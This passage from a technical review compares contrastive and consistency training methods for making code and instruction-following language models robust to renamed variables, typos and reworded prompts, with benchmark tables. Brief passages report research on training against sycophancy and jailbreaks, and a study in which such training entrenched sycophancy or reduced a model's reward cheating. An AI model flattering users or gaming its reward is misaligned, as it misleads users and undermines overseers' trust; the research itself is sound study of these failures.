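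Robustness to renaming didn't improve. With random names, the robust pass rate fell from 37.07% to 36.03%. The ordinary pass rate also fell, so the drop rate for this test stayed at about 32%. Renaming is the benchmark's main test of equivariance, and the recipe included name hiding to help with it. The smallest model gained about one point on each of the three renaming tests, but the middle one lost one to three points.

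ContraName is a contrastive method meant for renamed variables, but Zhang and colleagues published separate results for each transformation only for the three methods in the table, which don't include ContraName. Its effect on renaming is therefore unknown, and it could have helped there without clearly changing the syntax score.

### How far the negative result reaches

CodeFort gives little reason to use these contrastive losses in a code generator, but it doesn't rule out other versions. It tested them only on the smallest model, with equal weights for all losses and a temperature of 0.05. At equal weights, ContraSeq may have made up only about 2% of the total loss, which would explain its tiny effect even if the idea is sound. ContraToken had far more influence on training and made the results worse, so a larger weight would probably not have helped.

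Too little training is an unlikely explanation. The smallest model was trained for about 266,000 steps of 512 programs each, or roughly 136 million programs. The largest model was trained on only about 1.3 million and still gained a lot from data augmentation.

All three models belong to one family, and all the test problems are short Python functions. It is unknown whether a much stronger model would respond the same way. It might have less to gain, because it would already handle most dead code, or it might make better use of the information in a contrastive loss.

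Encoders did benefit from a contrastive term. In clone detection, their final score depends on the distance between summary vectors, which is close to what the loss optimises. A loss on a code generator's average hidden state, however, barely constrains the choice of any single token.

Newer work has not applied contrastive training to models that generate code. InvPT, which He and colleagues introduced in August 2026, trains encoders. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) uses data augmentation. It fine-tunes 14 versions of each of six base models to compare the effects of training on typos, changed words and rephrased sentences. Two other recent methods are closer to contrastive training, because one matches hidden states and the other teaches a model which programs are equivalent.

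### Editing one layer with CREME

CREME, a method from Liu, Hu and colleagues, pulls the hidden states of a changed prompt towards those of the original. Unlike a contrastive loss, it uses no negative examples. It updates one matrix in one layer, using only one pair of prompts.

CREME first looks for the layer where the change to the prompt lowers the pass rate most. As the model processes the changed prompt, CREME replaces the hidden states at one layer with those from the original prompt, then runs the later layers on them. It repeats this for every layer. If the pass rate is 60% with the original prompt, 20% with the changed prompt, and 50% with the changed prompt after replacement, the replacement has recovered (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 75%, of the loss. CREME then edits the layer where replacement recovers the largest share of the loss.

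The edit minimises

L = MSE(h̃, h) + 0.1 · MSE(h_new, h),

where MSE is the mean squared distance over all tokens, h holds the original prompt's hidden states before the edit, h_new its states after the edit, and h̃ the states of the changed prompt. The first term brings the two versions together, and the second keeps the original from moving. Nothing in this loss keeps unrelated prompts apart. What prevents collapse is probably the small size of the edit, which takes at most 20 steps.

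Liu, Hu and colleagues tested CREME on CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used prompts from HumanEval and MBPP with two kinds of change: missing prepositions, and missing letters combined with typos. The test included only prompts for which the change had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points, so the gap before CREME was large. Averaged over the eight combinations of model, benchmark and change, the pass rate was 68.7% on the original prompts and 23.4% on the changed ones. CREME raised the pass rate on the changed prompts to 37.3%, a relative gain of about 60%, but this recovered less than a third of the loss.

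An alternative even closer to a contrastive loss reached 33.9%. It trains small added matrices, called LoRA modules, to raise the cosine similarity between the two prompts' average states at a middle layer, again without negatives. So pulling representations together can help a code generator handle damaged wording, at least on prompts chosen because the model was sensitive to them. None of the compared methods used negatives, so the results don't show whether negatives would help.

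CREME's average recovery was about a fifth lower when it used a random middle layer. The most sensitive layers were usually late in CodeLlama and somewhat past the middle in Qwen2.5-Coder, where one layer stood out. CodeFort may therefore have compared hidden states at the wrong layer, since it takes the program averages for ContraSeq from the last one, though the evidence from CREME comes from different models and only from changes in wording.

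CREME recovered about 30% of the performance lost to wording changes, averaged over 20 kinds of change, but only 16% for rephrased sentences. Each edit was learned from one example and tested on other prompts with the same kind of change, so it is unclear how well the edits work on different kinds. Performance on unmodified prompts changed by less than one point.

None of these changes required a different answer. CREME's loss would be a poor fit for renaming because it matches the states at every position, including the variable's name, so it would push the states for `i` and `b` together at the edited layer. It also aligns the prompts from the end, so a typo that adds a token misaligns every earlier position by one token.

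### Learning to write equivalent code

*SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce transformations itself. In the first stage, the model receives a program and writes a different one that does the same thing. Reinforcement learning rewards it if the new program compiles and gives the same outputs on a set of tests. In the second stage, it learns to edit programs according to instructions. When it receives a task, it can rewrite the code without changing what it does and then make the requested edit.

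Like contrastive training, this method uses equivalent programs to teach the model about meaning. But the reward applies to what the model writes, so no one has to choose a layer, a position or a set of negatives. The model also can't lower its loss by ignoring variable names, because a program with inconsistent names would fail the tests.

Li and colleagues compared SemRep with the same base model, QwQ-32B, trained only on editing for the same total number of steps. They tested both on EditBench, a benchmark of real code edits, after applying transformations like *ReCode*'s to docstrings, syntax and format.

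| Model | Pass rate on transformed tasks (%) | Tasks with unchanged test results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 47.22 | 76.85 |
| QwQ-32B trained only on editing | 50.93 | 75.00 |
| GPT o4-mini | 53.70 | 83.33 |
| SemRep | 53.70 | 88.89 |

SemRep was 13.89 points more consistent than the model trained only on editing, a large difference. Training on edits alone had made the base model slightly less consistent, so the improvement doesn't simply come from more practice with the task. However, the second column also counts a task as consistent when a model fails both versions. SemRep's results changed less often, but the transformations lowered its pass rate about as much as the other model's. Both lost roughly 3 to 4 points from their pass rates on the ordinary tasks, which were 57.41% for SemRep and 53.70% for the model trained only on editing.

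The benchmark is also small. All these percentages are multiples of 1/108, which suggests 108 tasks. SemRep would then lead the model trained only on editing by three tasks in pass rate and fifteen in consistency. The reward also checks equivalence only on the available tests, so a rewrite that passes them but fails on some other input still gets full credit. Similarly, an unsafe rewrite can end up in a positive pair in contrastive training.

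## Results for differently worded instructions

Rewording an instruction normally leaves the correct answer unchanged, unlike renaming a variable in code, where the model may have to use the new name in its output. Invariance is therefore a safe goal for models that follow instructions. Contrastive training helped in its first test on an instruction-following model. In a later controlled comparison, however, it seldom beat ordinary training on several wordings of each task, a result similar to CodeFort's.

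### How CoIN builds its pairs

Yan and colleagues further trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets. Each example has an instruction, an input and an answer. The instruction might ask whether a sentence is grammatical, with the sentence as the input and "yes" or "no" as the answer.

CoIN's positive example has the same input and answer, but its instruction comes from another hand-written template for the same dataset. The negatives have the same instruction but a different input and answer. Yan and colleagues chose these hard negatives because examples from other tasks were too easy. The model already placed different tasks far apart, so the contrastive loss fell quickly and robustness hardly improved.

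The loss compares last-token hidden states, which worked better than averaging over all tokens or taking the maximum. But the training text includes the answer, so the last token belongs to the answer. The positive always has the same answer as the anchor, and the negatives always have different ones. A hidden state that encoded only the answer would therefore give a very low loss, even if the model still reacted to every change in the instruction.

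### Gains by kind of change

Yan and colleagues tested CoIN on ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks. The model had trained on these tasks but not on the instruction wordings used in the test. Each row of the table covers six instructions per dataset, and the figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Change to the instruction | Alpaca | Further ordinary training | CoIN | Gain over ordinary training |
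|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Replaced words | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random characters at the end | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

The average gain in these figures is 2.9 points, although the paper's abstract gives 2.5. Both trained models had the same training data, so the contrastive loss is the only difference between them.

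CoIN's training pairs were all paraphrases, but accuracy improved least on paraphrased instructions. The gap between accuracy on these and on the unchanged instructions grew from 1.3 points to 1.7 with CoIN. For instructions with replaced words, the gap shrank from 6.1 points to 3.6. These results are encouraging for typos and odd words, which were not in CoIN's training pairs. They are weaker evidence about paraphrasing, because there was little room to improve and the "unchanged" set already contained six wordings per dataset.

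The gains also depended on the task. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points at judging grammar and by 5.4 at deciding whether two sentences mean the same, but by only 1.7 at judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 1.4 at recognising sentiment. For grammar, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 9.2 to 3.9. Some of this improvement may come from better classification in general, because the negatives train the model to separate inputs with different answers. That would also explain why accuracy rose on unchanged instructions.

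### The controlled comparison

In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik published a much harder test. They trained the base versions of four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with tasks that were not used in training. Every dataset came with several templates, which often differed in structure as well as wording. For example, one question asks why somebody's view of a cinema screen was blocked. Some templates state the situation and then ask for the more plausible cause, while another lists both possible causes first and ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

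The main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives the average over all templates, followed by the score on the worst template.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 |
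| All templates, shuffled | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 |
| Templates with matching answers, shuffled | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.634 / 0.473 | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.663 / 0.477 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 |
| One template per batch | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 |
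| PPCL | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 |
| CoIN | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 |

On Llama3.2-1B, CoIN averaged 0.511, better than training on a single template (0.479) but worse than ordinary training with one template per batch (0.534). Extra training steps explain little of the gain from varied templates, since five passes over the single-template data reached only 0.494.

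The third row is the closest control for CoIN, which needs templates whose expected answers agree, because it shows ordinary training on the same restricted set. CoIN was 0.020 behind this control on both small models and about 0.01 ahead on both large ones. Larger models may make better use of the contrastive loss, but Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models in full and the large ones through LoRA modules, so size isn't the only difference.

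CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, and the best worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B, at 0.530. All the other methods that used varied templates did worse on that second measure than training on a single template.

However, neither lead holds on a different metric. Sadrieh and Štefánik also counted how often a model gave the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. On Qwen3-8B, the averages of all the methods on this metric were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. On Llama3.1-8B, CoIN's accuracy on the worst template was 44.9%, compared with 45.8% for a single template and 48.7% for PPCL. They reasonably consider this metric less informative because the model never has to write the answer, but a robust improvement should probably show up in both metrics.

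### Similar answers, different prompts

To find out why CoIN gained so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured its effect on the hidden states. They computed

D = (average similarity between wordings of one example) − (average similarity between different examples),

which is high when hidden states group inputs by meaning. They did this at the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to generate. The table gives D on the unseen tasks.

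| Position and training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of answer, CoIN | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| End of answer, best other method | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| End of prompt, CoIN | 0.210 | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| End of prompt, best other method | 0.260 | 0.132 | 0.063 | 0.022 |
| End of prompt, one template per dataset | 0.086 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

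CoIN separated examples far better than any other method when measured on the hidden state at the end of the answer. At the end of the prompt, it led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and was behind on the Llama models. When someone uses the model, the hidden state at the end of the answer can't affect that answer, because the model has already generated the text.

In a thesis that extends the comparison, Sadrieh concludes that CoIN aligns the representations of answers rather than prompts. The scores fit this explanation. Suppose the hidden state records only the answer, half the examples have the answer "yes" and half "no", and the vectors for the two answers have similarity −0.5. Different wordings of one example then have similarity 1, and different examples have an average similarity of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. D is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, about what CoIN achieved.

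Ordinary training on varied templates also improved the grouping at the end of the prompt, without any loss term on the hidden states. On Llama3.2-1B, D rose from 0.086 to 0.260. But D is only a rough guide to performance. On Qwen3-0.6B, CoIN had the highest D at the end of the prompt and still scored below all four ways of mixing templates in ordinary training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's weight or temperature, and a smaller weight might have worked better. Applying the loss at the end of the prompt is more promising, because the model can't solve the task there by reading the answer.

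### PPCL and unfamiliar tasks

PPCL, from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024), matches outputs, so there is no layer to choose. Sadrieh and Štefánik used its version for paraphrases, which compares average probabilities. The version for ordinary noise compares probabilities token by token.

On new examples from the training tasks, PPCL brought the Llama models' outputs closer together than any other method did. On Llama3.2-1B, for instance, the divergence at the answer was 0.011, compared with 0.047 after training on one template. But this consistency did not carry over to the unseen tasks, where the model's divergence with PPCL rose to 0.040, the highest of all the methods, compared with 0.033 for a single template.

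Ordinary training on shuffled templates had already lowered the divergence on familiar tasks to 0.015, so PPCL's extra term had little left to improve. A model with low divergence can still perform badly. The single-template model, for example, had one of the lower divergences on unseen tasks but by far the worst score on its worst template.

### When two wordings pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik also computed a separate gradient for each of several wordings of the same example within one training step. The average cosine similarity between two of these gradients was 0.54, so they pointed in roughly the same direction. But for 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 64% in Llama3.1-8B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs.

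These percentages sound worse than they are. If eight wordings had completely random signs, at least two would disagree on more than 99% of the parameters. A better measure of the damage is how much shorter the averaged gradient becomes. For T gradients of equal length with a cosine similarity of c between each pair, the average has

√( (1 + (T − 1)c) / T )

times the length of one gradient. With five wordings and c = 0.54, this is about 0.79, a loss of roughly a fifth. The measured losses were 18% to 20%.

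The conflict was strongest in the early layers. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of contested parameters fell by about 23 percentage points from the first layer to the last. Early layers are closer to the input words, so one would expect different wordings to need different changes there.

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend putting only one template in each batch, which keeps conflicting gradients out of the same update. The case for this is weaker than it looks. With small steps, updates from successive batches largely add up, so opposite changes can still cancel over time. Putting all the templates together raised the worst-template score on both small models and slightly raised the average on both large ones, but it lowered the best-template score on the small models, for example from 0.634 to 0.608 on Llama3.2-1B.

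Conflicting gradients are harder to avoid in contrastive training because the loss needs two wordings of an example in the same step. Sadrieh's thesis proposes resolving the conflict within the step. One method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest entries of each gradient, finds the majority sign for each parameter and averages only the entries with that sign. If a parameter's entries for three wordings are +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, while Prompt-TIES uses 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random and scales up the rest. On fully trained models, the two methods nearly halved the variation in a model's results on the same example, with little loss of accuracy.

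### Contrasting the output probabilities

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, moved the contrast from the hidden states to the output. Their method, CoIPO, uses a clean prompt, a noisy copy of it and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. It appends the correct answer to all three and compares the model's probabilities at the answer's tokens. If p̃, p and q are the probabilities after the noisy, clean and unrelated prompts, the loss is

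L = Σ D_KL(p̃ ‖ p) − Σ D_KL(p̃ ‖ q),

summed over those tokens. For a question with two possible answers, suppose that the clean prompt gives them 90% and 10%, the noisy one 60% and 40%, and the unrelated one 50% each. The two divergences are 0.31 and 0.02, so the loss is 0.29. If the noisy prompt also gave 90% and 10%, the loss would be −0.37.

This avoids CoIN's shortcut, because each prediction comes from the state just before the token, when the model hasn't read it yet. But the second term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss by pushing the unrelated prompt's predictions further away. With InfoNCE, this pushing stops once the positive is clearly nearest. The printed loss also has no term that directly rewards the correct answer.

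The table gives the average accuracy in percent over clean prompts and four kinds of noise, on five GLUE datasets. The training data for all the trained models included noisy prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 46.64 | 54.72 | 58.60 | 63.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.24 | 76.85 | 81.48 | 83.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 77.45 | 79.82 | 71.86 | 83.93 |
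| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 80.42 | 84.02 | 81.72 | 85.00 |

CoIPO performed best at every size, while CoIN did worse than ordinary training on the two largest models. At 14 billion parameters, CoIN also did worse than no training. So CoIN's small advantage on the 8-billion-parameter models in the other comparison probably doesn't mean that CoIN works better on larger models.

Much of CoIPO's gain is a general improvement in accuracy. On Alpaca, it beat CoIN by 5.1 points on clean prompts and by 5.3 on average. Noise lowered CoIPO's accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 after ordinary training. The results on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are better evidence of invariance, because noise lowered accuracy by 0.5 points with CoIPO and by 1.4 with ordinary training.

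Ordinary training on Alpaca was also a weak baseline. It lowered accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 62% to 41% on clean prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two possible answers. CoIPO led by one point on the largest model, where ordinary training worked better.

### Learning from the majority answer

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without being given correct answers. The method poses each question in several wordings, treats the model's majority answer as correct, and skips the question if no answer gets more than half the votes. One part of the loss trains the model to give the majority answer under every wording. Another part takes the wordings where the model was unsure or gave a different answer, and moves their output probabilities towards the average for the wordings where it gave the majority answer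 most confidently.

They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings lead to the same answer. With V wordings, of which n_c lead to answer c, this is

P = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / ( V(V − 1) ).

If seven of ten wordings lead to one answer and three to another, P is (42 + 6)/90, or 53%.

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points over 11 datasets, and the F1 score by 8.9. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, so also matching the probabilities added about half a point of F1 and no agreement. An older method that matches the probabilities of all wordings, without a majority vote, raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

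The quality of the majority answers limits how well the method works. A majority existed for 94% of the validation questions, but the majority answers had an F1 score of only 59.5. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

### Matching hidden states without negatives

Irpan and colleagues used their questions with misleading hints to train models against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The loss of their method, activation consistency training, is the average of

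‖ h_θ(hinted) − h_θ₀(plain) ‖²

over all layers and over the positions at the end that both prompts share. Here h is a hidden state, θ are the parameters in training and θ₀ are the original ones.

The loss uses no negatives, but its targets come from the original model and stay fixed, which prevents the trained model from giving every prompt the same vector. If the original model gives two questions different hidden states, the trained model has to reproduce the difference. The loss also covers the last positions of the prompt, where CoIN changed little.

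Overwriting Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at every layer had made it resist the hint 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a single middle layer, which gave Irpan and colleagues reason to match every layer in training. They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing this method with one that fine-tunes the model to give its own answer to the plain question when it sees the hinted one. Both methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, though matching hidden states tended to reduce it a little more. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in misleading text. Neither method harmed general knowledge.

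Both methods copy the model's behaviour on the plain prompt, including its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied them to models with known bad habits. In a sycophantic model, matching hidden states increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8% and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. In a model that cheated to get a higher reward, the same training reduced the cheating in all 20 runs, by 55.2% on average. The training can therefore increase or reduce a fault, even when the loss works as intended.

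Contrastive training does make sentence vectors stable, which is a simpler task. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) left the encoder BERT unchanged and trained a small network to compress its sentence vectors from 768 numbers to 128. The training combined InfoNCE on pairs of original and damaged sentences with a loss for reconstructing the original BERT vector. With 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs deleted, the damaged sentence's vector still identified the original among 3,000 sentences 47% of the time, compared with about 13% for the next best encoder, a version of SimCSE.

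Removing most of a sentence's content words changes its meaning, so this tests recognition more than invariance to rewording. When Heydari and colleagues replaced up to about half of the content words with synonyms, CDAE and SimCSE performed almost equally well. They did not test whether the new vectors are useful for other tasks, and a separate network for producing vectors does not help a model that has to write an answer.

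### Checks for a new method

CoIN's diagnosis is a reason to measure similarity at the end of the prompt and compare it with the similarity between unrelated examples. Hejabi and colleagues measured it there and found that Flip-Flop Consistency brought different wordings of a question closer together on 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.04 on average. They also checked that questions with different answers stayed apart. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the distance within each class of answers fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032.

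The test should use wordings that were not used in training. For each of three datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on five or ten of the 15 templates and tested on the last five. Performance and agreement generally improved with more training templates. However, the training and test tasks were the same, and PPCL's results show that consistency on familiar tasks can disappear on new ones, so new wordings and new tasks need separate tests.

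A template's overall score can hide much of the effect of wording. If two templates each lead to correct answers on a different half of the questions, both score 50%, even though every answer depends on the wording. In Sadrieh's experiments, such interactions between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples, and for over 70% on some tasks. A good test should therefore compare the answers to each question as well as their accuracy.

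A contrastive method must be compared with ordinary training on the same wordings for the same number of steps. It should also be compared with training on a single wording, because varied wordings don't always help. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 52 tasks in which LoRA training with varied prompts did not consistently improve robustness. That fits the results for Llama3.1-8B, also trained with LoRA, whose worst-template score fell after ordinary training on varied templates. In such a case, a contrastively trained model could be more robust than one given ordinary training on the same wordings and still be less robust than one trained on a single wording.
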